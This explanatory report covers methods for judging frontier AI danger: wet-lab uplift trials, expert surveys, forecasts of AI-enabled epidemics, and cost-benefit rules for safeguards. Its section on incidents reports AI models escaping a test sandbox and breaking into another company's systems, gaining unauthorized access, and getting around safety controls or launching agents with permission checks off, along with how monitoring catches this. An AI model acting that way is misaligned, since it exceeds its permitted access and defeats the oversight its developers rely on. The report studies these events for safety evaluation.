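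Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that if the model had doubled the odds of success, their trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Such a trial would therefore miss a doubling about 64% of the time, and if the model had no effect, it would correctly find no significant effect about 95% of the time. Using the likelihood ratios explained in the previous section, a "not significant" result alone should cut the odds of a doubling by only about a third. The actual counts are somewhat stronger evidence against a doubling, because the internet group did slightly better. But Active Site, which ran the trial, writes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that "one or two lucky participants can swing the result", and two more successes in the model group would have put it ahead.

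To get more out of the data, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to a chatbot multiplies success in a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect is positive. People with models also got further in 21 of 22 monitored steps, but these are not 22 separate pieces of evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the early ones. The researchers disclose that they chose the combined analysis after the trial. Its most useful result is probably the upper end of the range, which makes it unlikely that chatbots of mid-2025 tripled a novice's chances in tasks like these.

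Tasks can also be too easy. In 2024, Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot with eight people and saw no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those without the model. A trial can't detect much uplift when people succeed without the model or when nearly everyone fails.

### Harmless tasks and willing volunteers

The tasks in these trials are stand-ins for making a weapon. In the wet-lab trial, participants didn't have to find a laboratory, obtain materials, or join the steps into one continuous project. Hong and colleagues also simplified some tasks. Leaving out the difficult parts makes success easier for both groups, but it could bias the measured uplift in either direction. If a chatbot is most useful for planning and buying equipment, the trial understated its help. If attackers mostly fail at something a chatbot can't fix, such as getting the materials, the trial overstated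 how much its help matters.

Written plans are further removed from a real attack, and Anthropic calls its text-based trials substantially weaker proxies for one. A plan can earn 63% of the marks and still be useless because of one error. A low score might also be less reassuring than it looks, because a real attacker could find an error in the laboratory and fix it.

Another problem is that the volunteers differ from real attackers. Four fifths of the participants in the wet-lab trial were undergraduates in or near Boston, who received an hourly wage and a bonus for finishing. They couldn't study at home or ask a friend for help. An attacker could spend years on the work, recruit a partner with training, and practice getting good answers out of the model. But attackers rarely have a well-stocked laboratory, and they have to worry about the police. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for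 reporting such evaluations, warns that the right incentives may greatly change participants' performance, so a developer should at least report what it paid people for.

Many participants also seem to have used the models poorly. All 153 had four hours of training in how to use a chatbot, but 40% of those given models never uploaded a picture, even though a photograph of a failed experiment is an obvious thing to ask about. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. People who used the models more didn't succeed more often at growing cells, which is some evidence that asking more questions wouldn't have been enough, though asking better ones might have helped.

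### What the model is compared with

OpenAI and Anthropic define dangerous help against different baselines. OpenAI's High threshold uses the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's 2025 system card used those available in 2023. A trial can't exactly recreate either baseline, but the wet-lab trial came close by giving its comparison group the internet of 2025 and blocking every known AI tool, including the summaries above search results.

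Keeping the control group from using AI is getting harder. Four of the 76 people in that group admitted to occasionally using AI anyway, although excluding them changed none of the conclusions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* points out that drug trials rarely have this problem, because patients usually can't buy the experimental drug themselves. Students who have relied on chatbots for years may also be worse at searching without one than students were in 2021, which would make the model look more helpful than it is.

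Even a perfect comparison with 2021 would answer only one of a developer's questions. In a hypothetical trial, 6% of novices succeed with the internet alone, 11% with a model anyone can already download, and 12% with the developer's new model. The new model adds six percentage points compared with 2021, so it has a dangerous ability, but releasing it adds only one point to what people could achieve with the downloadable model. The developer should use the six-point difference to decide whether the model needs safeguards at all, and the one-point difference to help judge how much harm the release could cause. Measuring both differences requires a third group, which the wet-lab trial didn't have.

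Safety refusals also affect the comparison. In a 2023 experiment, the research organization RAND found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without language models. But participants used ordinary public versions, which often refused their requests, so the result is weak evidence about the models' underlying knowledge. OpenAI gave the experts in its 2024 trial a research version, and Anthropic removed the safeguards from Claude for its trials. In the wet-lab trial, the companies switched off their filters for dangerous requests. Models can still refuse without these filters because of their training, though they are less likely to when the tasks are harmless.

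Scale Labs, which ran the computer-based trial with the biosecurity organization SecureBio and two universities, reported that refusals did not seem to hinder participants much. A trial with safeguards on can show how risky the finished product is, but it cannot show that the model lacks the ability.

### Results about last year's models

The wet-lab trial ended in August 2025, and its results came out in February 2026. Companies launched four new frontier models during the trial, according to a post by one of its senior authors (METR, 2026). A company usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, but this trial took four people more than a year to prepare and run. Anthropic, which supported the trial, called the results ambiguous, especially because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

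The delay matters much more for a reassuring result than for a worrying one. If people with a 2025 model do far better than people without one, a stronger model will probably help them at least as much, but if the 2025 model doesn't help, we can't conclude that its successors won't. By June 2026, Anthropic thought that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That judgment is about well-resourced actors rather than the novices in the wet-lab trial, but it shows how quickly an old result can stop being useful.

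In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a SecureBio and RAND reanalysis from November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found direct evidence of this in the participants' conversations and notebooks. One task included choosing the right materials and method, a step that needed only a computer. The original analysis recorded 56 people in the model group as requesting the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) finished the task, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. But many had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination and method that could work, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41%.

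The models had often given these people wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered, and handle badly written questions much better. This makes the 2025 result a poor guide to current models, but a new trial still might not find a large uplift, since people with the right materials might have failed in the lab for other reasons.

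### Whether the trials are worth it

The wet-lab trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,000 per participant. That is between METR's estimates for two leading biology benchmarks, which are roughly $0.4 million and $2.9 million. A skeptic could object that the trial gave an ambiguous answer about models that companies have since replaced, but benchmarks also date quickly, as new models often beat them within months. Much of a trial's cost is fixed, so adding another model is fairly cheap once the participants are there.

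The stronger reason to pay for such a trial is that this one changed people's minds. Biologists and practiced forecasters had predicted that 12% of novices would succeed without models and 27% with them. Both figures were far too high, and METR reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat. Nobody could have learned this from a quiz, on which the same models were outscoring virologists. Developers also increasingly depend on tests that involve people. In a review of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR observed that the company's conclusion about biological and chemical weapons rested mostly on experts and non-experts probing the model. Such probing usually lacks the comparison group that a trial provides.

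METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the faster tests that developers run on every model. If a trial shows more uplift than expected, the developer tightens its safeguards. As METR acknowledges, this works only if the release is reversible and a few months of extra risk are tolerable. A release isn't reversible once the developer has published the model's weights.

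Better design would improve these trials as much as more money would. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, recommends measuring success at many points along a task instead of asking once whether uplift occurred. Because more people succeed at each step than at the whole task, the same number of participants can reveal smaller effects, although researchers should choose the steps in advance. With larger pilots, researchers could find tasks that are too hard or too easy before the main trial begins. They can also keep the participants' questions and put them to each new model, as the reanalysis suggests. This can't measure what people would do with the better answers, but it takes days instead of months and could show when an old result no longer holds.

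Trials with experts are the most obvious gap. METR wants researchers to start piloting them now, because expert teams are harder to recruit and success is harder to define in new research than in a known procedure.

A developer should also decide before the trial how much uplift would make it act, because that determines how many people the trial needs. METR gives 15 percentage points as an example of a result that would matter for policy. With a baseline success rate of 6%, about 85 people per group would be enough to detect an increase of that size. If a developer thinks six points would be dangerous, it needs the 385 per group calculated above, and a trial of 150 people that finds no uplift should not reassure it.

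## Expert judgement, forecasts and incidents as evidence

A trial with volunteers can measure how much a chatbot helps a beginner grow cells, but not how many people will attempt an attack next year or whether a model could do the job of the researchers who built it. To answer questions like these, a developer has to ask experts, combine many small estimates into a large one, or learn from accidents.

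### How to ask experts

If a developer asks several experts for a number in the same meeting, the first confident answer tends to pull the others toward it. Structured elicitation procedures are designed to avoid this. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) used one called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert first works alone, writing down their reasons and giving four numbers for every question: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies in that range. The experts then discuss their answers in a workshop with a facilitator, and each revises their own alone. Finally, the researchers combine the results.

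This takes a lot of work. For one scenario, a ransomware attack on a smaller company, each expert had to make 50 estimates, twice. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. One expert's estimate for attacks with AI was three times lower than the figure the team had supplied for attacks without it, which the expert had apparently not noticed. Another gave the same answer however capable the AI was supposed to be.

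The researchers also checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as people who know they disagree with their peers perhaps should. Some did, but others hardly did. This check compares the experts only with one another, so it would not detect an error that all nine shared.

To compare them with the truth, someone has to ask questions that will have known answers. A forecaster is well calibrated if things the forecaster calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it didn't:

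Forecast 80%, and it happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04  
Forecast 80%, and it doesn't happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

A lower Brier score is better. A forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance scores 0.25, while one whose 80% forecasts come true four times in five averages 0.16 on those forecasts.

### Anthropic's surveys of its own staff

As early as May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic surveyed its employees about whether a model could replace some of them. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had saturated most of the automated tests of research ability, and the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members.

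The most important question put to the 16 participants was whether the model could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Five at first chose something other than the lowest-risk answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

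The lowest-risk answer in Anthropic's survey was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 respondents had privately put the chance at 40%, they would all have ticked it, giving Anthropic unanimous support for a claim that the risk was very low. METR also objected to the framing. The introduction described the survey as a main input to ruling the threshold in or out, and the key question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". And because Anthropic followed up only with people who had given worrying answers, it could find only mistakes that overstated the risk. METR saw summaries of those conversations and found no sign of strong pressure.

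METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied very little on the survey and mainly on its own tests of the model and the fact that people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research.

For its next model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic surveyed 18 people on whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One thought it already could, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to after three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic did not follow up with respondents this time, but suspected that doing so would have lowered the numbers. It called the results consistent with the model being unable to replace such an employee. Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic should have asked whether the results were inconsistent with the model being able to, and they were not. A result that would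 be unsurprising either way has a likelihood ratio near 1, so it is weak evidence. Anthropic based the decision mainly on the judgment of one official, its Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked with employees and watched how research was going.

The employees had a conflict of interest, because they were judging their employer's product and a worrying answer would have meant more work and perhaps delay. But they may also have been biased in the other direction. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Over half of the staff think AI could by then take on at least 80% of their current work, while only 5% of American workers think so about their own jobs. People who expect this much from AI might overrate the model they are judging,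 and there's no reason to think the two biases cancel out.

How Anthropic spends its money is harder to bias than a survey answer. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that junior technical jobs have made up a smaller share of the company's hiring, and that by August its AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. The change in hiring is some evidence that models can do part of a beginner's work, although a company may hire fewer beginners for other reasons. The agents' hours are weaker evidence, because people have to check what the agents produce, and reading all of it would take even non-technical employees half their working week.

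By September, Anthropic had a better test, an internal one called CoBench. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 still gives staff experience as the most important reason for concluding that the model can't replace researchers, but it also reports a CoBench result. In the test, a model gets a snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages from a past date and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a full substitute for its researchers would score at least 85%, and the new model scored less. The 85% is a guess, but the problems have known answers, unlike the survey questions.

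METR recommended that Anthropic survey a larger sample of employees, use neutral wording and offer an answer such as "<1% chance". Anthropic could also test the same employees' judgment by asking them to predict the next model's CoBench score before anyone runs the test, then publishing how close they came. After a few models, readers would know whose opinions of a model's research ability had been reliable.

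### Forecasts of an AI-enabled epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran a much larger exercise on biological weapons. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people who had done very well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. They asked how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that likelihood would change if AI reached certain abilities or if governments and companies took certain precautions.

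In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the annual chance of such an epidemic at 0.3%, or about one in 330 years at a constant rate. The median estimate rose to 1.5%, or about one in 67 years, if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a written test about failed experiments. It was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. In that scenario, it fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

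The experts' median was 1.5% for an AI that does well on a written test and 1.25% for one that lets half of all non-experts make a live virus, though the second is surely more dangerous. The gap is small for guesses of this kind, but it suggests that the experts meant something like "several times higher" and that the decimals carry little information.

Most participants in the study thought that AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. The experts' condition has therefore been met, but their estimate of a 1.5% yearly risk may not apply. People who thought this ability was at least five years away may have been imagining a much more capable AI, one that could also guide a beginner through the laboratory work. In the wet-lab trial, novices with models that outscored virologists on a written test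 did no better on the core tasks. The institute would need to ask its experts again, now that they know how early a model can pass the test.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches a similar figure with a simple model based on historical cases, expert opinion and rates of comparable events. The model assumes that AI raises the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which the report equates to 12,000 extra expected deaths a year. This implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic (12,000 divided by 0.85%). If a typical epidemic killed 100,000 people instead, the expected toll would be 850 a year. The estimate therefore depends as much on the assumed size of an epidemic that has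 never happened as on the assumed effects of AI. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report and gave similar medians, but this is only mildly reassuring because people in a small field have mostly read the same evidence.

### Building a risk estimate from its parts

SaferAI, the research organization behind the elicitation study of cyberattacks, wants developers to calculate risk directly instead of inferring it from capability. Murray and colleagues modeled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each, they estimated how many attackers there are, how many attempts each makes per year, how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much damage a successful attempt does. Multiplying these four numbers gives the expected damage per year. They began with attacks that make little or no use of AI, then asked how each factor would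 change if attackers had a model able to solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks.

An attack has several steps, and the attacker has to complete all of them, so the chance of success is also a product:

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × … × P(step n | step n − 1)

Suppose an attack has five steps and an attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at each. The whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time. If AI raises each chance to 60%, the attack succeeds almost 8% of the time, or two and a half times as often. But an expert who estimates each chance ten points too high would overstate the attack's overall chance of success by just as much, so the model can turn slight but consistent optimism or pessimism into a large error.

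The human experts worked on only one of the nine scenarios. For the thousands of estimates in the others, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. On the scenario that both groups covered, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the increase in total risk based on the human estimates could be more than ten times as large as the increase based on the simulated ones.

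In the models, the AI of late 2025 increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in the other two, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, which is possible. But they also tended to give narrower ranges than those in the baseline. Cutting off the small chance of very high damage lowers the average, so the calculated risk could fall even if AI had changed nothing.

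Murray and colleagues rightly advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their risk model is more useful for finding out what people disagree about. Their nine experts differed far more over quantities, such as how many people would attack, than over the chance of completing a step. A developer that spent its whole budget measuring whether an AI model can complete each step would learn from this that the larger uncertainty was in the quantities.

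### Are probabilities of catastrophe worth anything?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they start from the premise that a government owes people reasons when it restricts their freedom, and that an estimate has no authority without a method to support it. They then try to show that none of the available methods works.

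An insurer can estimate a driver's risk by counting the accidents of similar drivers, who form a reference class. Human extinction by AI has no reference class. People have tried using animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as reference classes, but neither is evidence about whether someone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A good theory can sometimes substitute for a count of past events when estimating a risk. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, know how frequency falls with size, and can calculate roughly how large an asteroid would have to be to cause such a catastrophe. There is no comparable theory of technological progress or of how governments will respond to it.

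People's judgments of AI risk differ widely. In a 2022 tournament whose participants spent months trying to persuade one another, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction before 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no track record could prove a forecaster's skill at predicting such events, so people can't use one as a reason to trust a forecaster whose reasoning they don't understand. They imagine one forecaster whose probabilities are always exactly right and another whose probabilities are also right, except that they never go below 1%. Telling the two apart by their average scores would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that forecasters'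 estimates of AI risk are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to join the field or take up forecasting.

The scoring premise is weaker than those numbers make it look. The calculation mixes the rare events with many ordinary ones, and the two forecasters in it answer different questions. Someone who looked only at the unlikely events would find the error much sooner. If a forecaster gives 1% to 300 independent events that each have a one-in-a-million chance, almost certainly none will happen, and by the rule of three this is already evidence that 1% was too high. But a record on earthquakes or coups wouldn't show skill with AI, so the premise about reference classes still holds, and the argument depends mostly on it.

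A more serious reply is that governments can't avoid judging how likely a catastrophe is by refusing to give a number. Suppose a $1 billion precaution would certainly prevent a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. On a simple comparison of costs and benefits, the precaution is worth buying if the chance of the catastrophe is above 0.1%. A government that declines to buy it is acting as if the chance were lower. If officials write down their estimate, others can at least argue with it and check related predictions later.

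Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and they expect restrictions on AI development to be unnecessary and probably harmful. A reader who commented on the essay objected that if the risk can't be estimated, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that policies should also make sense if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to limit freedom. That is a respectable political principle, but it doesn't follow from forecasts being unreliable.

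Another commenter asked how useful a single probability of doom is to a policymaker, who needs to know how much a particular action would change it. Experts in the biological risk study did estimate such a change, a fall from 1.25% to 0.4%. The difference is probably more useful than either figure alone, because an expert who is too pessimistic in general may be too pessimistic about both.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also applies much less to the decisions that developers make. They accept that forecasts may help companies, and that people can usefully forecast milestones such as benchmark scores, because those forecasts can soon be checked. Cyberattacks are frequent enough to be counted, so a developer can reasonably use a forecast of how many more phishing attacks a model will cause, even if no one should give much weight to the developer's estimate of the risk of human extinction.

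### Risk and uncertainty

The distinction between risk and uncertainty in the economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921) helps explain the dispute. Knight used "risk" for cases where people know the odds, either by calculation, as with dice, or by counting many similar cases. A champagne maker can't tell which bottles will burst but knows roughly what share will, and can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. Knight used "uncertainty" for cases too unlike any others to group and count. How often a filter fails on a known type of attack is close to a risk. The chance of an unprecedented catastrophe is an uncertainty, even if someone estimates it at 3%.

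In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes a way to separate the two. If you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, you might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3, the share among the sides you have seen. But you have seen a star on only one of the six sides, so the evidence for a star, which Lohn calls Belief, is 1/6. Up to four sides could have stars, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 measures your ignorance, and it would shrink if you saw more sides.

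An expert who gives a 25% chance of catastrophe might have strong evidence, with 25% of it for catastrophe and 75% against, or almost no evidence, with 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance. The ratio of for to against is one to three in both cases. Lohn suggests that whenever policymakers hear a probability, they also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

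Developers could usefully answer these questions in their own reports. When OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, it described Plausibility and left out Belief. But the method isn't enough to decide what to do. If ignorance is 99.6%, nearly every catastrophe is plausible and hardly any has evidence behind it, so the numbers can't be used to rank precautions. They do show that more evidence would be worth gathering.

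### What one incident can show

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing some of its models when they escaped their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them, and broke into parts of Hugging Face. Astra was not involved. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported that Anthropic models also gained unauthorized access to other systems during tests, but didn't have to escape because someone had accidentally given them internet access.

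One such incident is enough to disprove the claim that current models cannot break out of a test and attack another company, whatever their benchmark scores. Any safety argument that depended on that claim no longer holds.

A single incident is weak evidence of how often such incidents happen. If a company records one break-in in a year, and break-ins occur independently at a steady rate, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one in forty years to more than five a year. To turn a count into a rate per test, an outsider would also need to know how many similar tests ran without trouble. Incidents at more than one company make it unlikely that one firm's odd setup was to blame, but they don't show how many tests ran without trouble.

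An incident count also includes only the incidents that somebody noticed. OpenAI's chief scientist said the company had underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face and so was not monitoring it. A company that thinks a model is harmless tends to watch it less, notice fewer problems, and take the lack of problems as a sign that it was right.

The break-in was therefore also a test of OpenAI's forecasts, and the company failed it. OpenAI published no probability, so we can't score how badly. If it had put the chance of such an escape at 5%, the Brier score for that forecast would be 0.90, where 1 is the worst possible. Even that wouldn't show that its forecasts are bad in general, because one in twenty of the events that a perfectly calibrated forecaster rates at 5% will happen. The biosecurity experts also underestimated models when they expected them to take years longer than they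 did to match virologists. Forecasters made the opposite error on the wet-lab trial, where they expected far more novices to succeed than did. Developers should therefore record forecasts about capability separately from forecasts about its effects in the world and correct each for its own errors, rather than simply shift every forecast toward danger.

More monitoring will make future incidents more informative. Constantin reported that OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning on its more capable models and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. When Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 inside the company, it found the model getting around safety controls, or starting other agents with permission checks switched off, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. This is close to an incident rate, and readers can compare it with the figure for the next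 model. However, it covers only what the monitors caught, and could still mean nearly 100 cases per million completions.

Companies could also learn from one another's incidents if they reported them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) cites a reporting system that NASA has run for American aviation since 1976. Reports are voluntary and confidential, and nobody uses them to punish the people who file them. A pilot who nearly lands on the wrong runway can therefore report it, and safety staff can learn from it before a similar mistake causes a crash.

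## Deciding when a danger can be neither shown nor ruled out

A developer can run tests, pay for a trial, question experts and study past incidents, and still not know whether a model is above a capability threshold. It has to decide how to treat the model anyway. People may die if it treats a dangerous model as safe, but treating a safe model as dangerous wastes money and keeps a useful product from people who need it. Philosophers of science call this inductive risk, the risk of harm from accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one.

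### How strong the evidence has to be

The philosopher Richard Rudner made the classic argument about inductive risk in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). He started from the premise that a scientist's job includes accepting and rejecting hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, and Rudner held that this is partly an ethical question. Scientists therefore make ethical judgments as part of their work, and can't leave them all to politicians.

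We would want to be much surer before accepting that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project physicists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not set off an unstoppable chain reaction.

Richard Jeffrey argued in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists should only report how probable a hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and that the people who act on it should weigh the stakes. For example, a doctor about to inoculate a child needs to be surer that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus than a vet about to inoculate a monkey does, so no single verdict of "accepted" suits both. A safety team that followed Jeffrey would report, say, a 15% chance that a model is above the threshold, and leave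 the release decision to others.

Rudner had expected this reply and objected that a scientist who reports a probability of 15% has to accept the hypothesis that the probability is 15%. Jeffrey answered that people can have a degree of belief without accepting any further hypothesis about it, which seems right.

Heather Douglas gave an answer to Jeffrey that is harder to rebut. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), she pointed out that scientists make risky choices long before they have a probability to report. In one of her examples, researchers fed dioxin to rats and looked for liver tumors. Three groups of pathologists examined the same slides over twelve years and reached different tumor counts, because some slides were borderline. Counting the borderline cases as tumors makes a false alarm more likely, and leaving them out raises the chance of missing a real danger. Any probability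 that a statistician later calculates depends on those choices.

AI developers also get borderline results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a quiz of 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical side of making biological weapons, with an indicative threshold of 80%. Astra answered 38 correctly, a score of 63%. But it refused or only partly answered 16 others, and if those count as correct, its score is 90%. Whether Astra is above the threshold therefore depends on how OpenAI treats those 16 questions. OpenAI reports both scores and treats the result as above the threshold, which is the cautious choice because an attacker might get past the refusals.

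In a later book, *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas argued that values may properly affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but can't serve as evidence themselves. For example, a safety team may demand stronger proof that a model is harmless if an error could kill people, but the expense of a delay is not evidence that the model is harmless.

Douglas is right that a safety team can't make its work free of values, but developers should still take Jeffrey's advice and publish their probabilities. A health ministry might fear an epidemic more than a developer does, and it could use the published probability to make its own decision.

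### A rule for acting on a small probability

Economists have a simple way to work out how much evidence is enough. Suppose that a set of safeguards costs c, and that if the model is dangerous, the safeguards avert an expected loss of L. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous. The developer pays c either way. Without the safeguards, the expected loss is higher by p × L. The safeguards are therefore worth their cost when

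p × L > c, which is the same as p > c/L

Suppose the safeguards cost $100 million (c) and would prevent a loss of $10 billion (L), so that c/L is 1%. A developer that sees more than a 1% chance of danger should then adopt the safeguards, even if it thinks the model is probably harmless.

L is the expected loss that safeguards would avert if the model is dangerous. It is smaller than the cost of a catastrophe, because a dangerous model may never cause one and safeguards may fail to prevent it. If a dangerous model has a 5% chance of leading to an attack that costs $250 billion, the expected loss is $12.5 billion. If safeguards would prevent 80% of that loss, L is $10 billion.

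The threshold rises with the cost of the precaution. All of these figures are invented:

| Precaution | Cost (c) | Loss averted if the model is dangerous (L) | Worth adopting if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters and better security | $100 million | $10 billion | 1% |
| Delay of two months | $1 billion | $10 billion | 10% |
| Halt of a year | $5 billion | $10 billion | 50% |

When a developer says that it "cannot rule out" a danger, it is usually about to add safeguards without having shown that the model is dangerous. The rule explains why this is sensible when safeguards impose little burden. In the earlier example of the easy test, the developer lowered its estimate from 20% to 3% after the model failed. That is still above the 1% threshold, so the developer should keep the filters. It could drop them after a second, independent failure, which would lower the estimate to about 0.4%.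 Until then, it doesn't have to settle whether the true figure is 3% or 90%, because it would keep the filters in either case.

The same evidence doesn't justify a year-long halt, which would be worthwhile only if the developer thought the model more likely dangerous than not. If the filters are already in place, the case for a halt is even weaker. The filters prevent $10 billion of the $12.5 billion expected loss, so a halt could prevent only the remaining $2.5 billion. Since a halt costs $5 billion, it would not be worthwhile even if the developer were certain that the model was dangerous.

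This conclusion depends heavily on the size of the catastrophe. If an attack would do a hundred times as much damage, the loss remaining after the filters is $250 billion, and a $5 billion halt is worthwhile at any probability above 2%. People who agree about the test scores may therefore still disagree about halting AI development, because they disagree about how bad the worst case is or how well the safeguards work.

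A short pause for more testing can be worthwhile even when a halt is not. Suppose a developer has no filters, puts p at 40% and is considering the year-long halt in the table. Going ahead has an expected cost of $4 billion and halting costs $5 billion, so it would go ahead. With a perfect test, the developer could halt only if the model was dangerous, and its expected cost would fall to 40% of $5 billion, or $2 billion. The test is therefore worth up to $2 billion to the developer. Real tests are worth less because their results are sometimes wrong, but a delay of a few weeks to run one could easily cost less than it saves.

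### What is missing from the rule

The biggest omission is that the developer bears nearly all of c, while most of L falls on other people. If the company expects lawsuits and lost sales to cost it only a tenth of the harm, it will count L as $1 billion and wait until p reaches 10% before buying a precaution that society would want at 1%.

Safeguards also burden people other than the developer, because filters block people with good intentions. Security staff often write a small working attack to check whether a flaw in their own software is real. According to the Astra system card, the model completed only 2.4% of such tasks with its standard safeguards and 92% for users whom OpenAI had approved for defensive work. A hospital without that approval might leave a flaw unfixed, and a full estimate of c would include that risk.

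The rule also treats a 1% chance of losing $10 billion as equal to a certain loss of $100 million. Most people would pay more than the average loss to avoid a disaster they couldn't recover from, which is one reason they buy insurance. Taking that preference into account would lower the threshold below c/L. Some would add that nobody may impose a risk of death on people who haven't agreed to it, however the costs and losses compare.

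Finally, p and L are guesses. If L could be ten times higher or lower, the 1% threshold could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, and a company that wants a particular answer can choose an L that produces it. The rule is still useful because anyone who applies it has to state their guesses, and some decisions stay the same across a very wide range of values.

### Two precautionary decisions in 2025

Anthropic faced such a decision when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company's policy called for a stricter set of protections, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled this out for every earlier model. It had not established that Opus 4 could give such help, but it couldn't rule it out either, partly because the model's uplift in the written trial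 was so close to the company's limit. Under the policy then in force, Anthropic had to treat a model as above the threshold if it couldn't show that the model was below it. So it released Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, including classifiers that check what users ask and what the model answers, and stronger security against theft of the model.

Anthropic later wrote that it had been able to do this alone and "at reasonable costs" to its operations. It published no figure, so we can't calculate c/L, but the decision looks right for almost any plausible values. Even if c were $100 million and L only $1 billion, the threshold would be 10%, and it would have been hard to argue from Anthropic's evidence that the chance of danger was below that.

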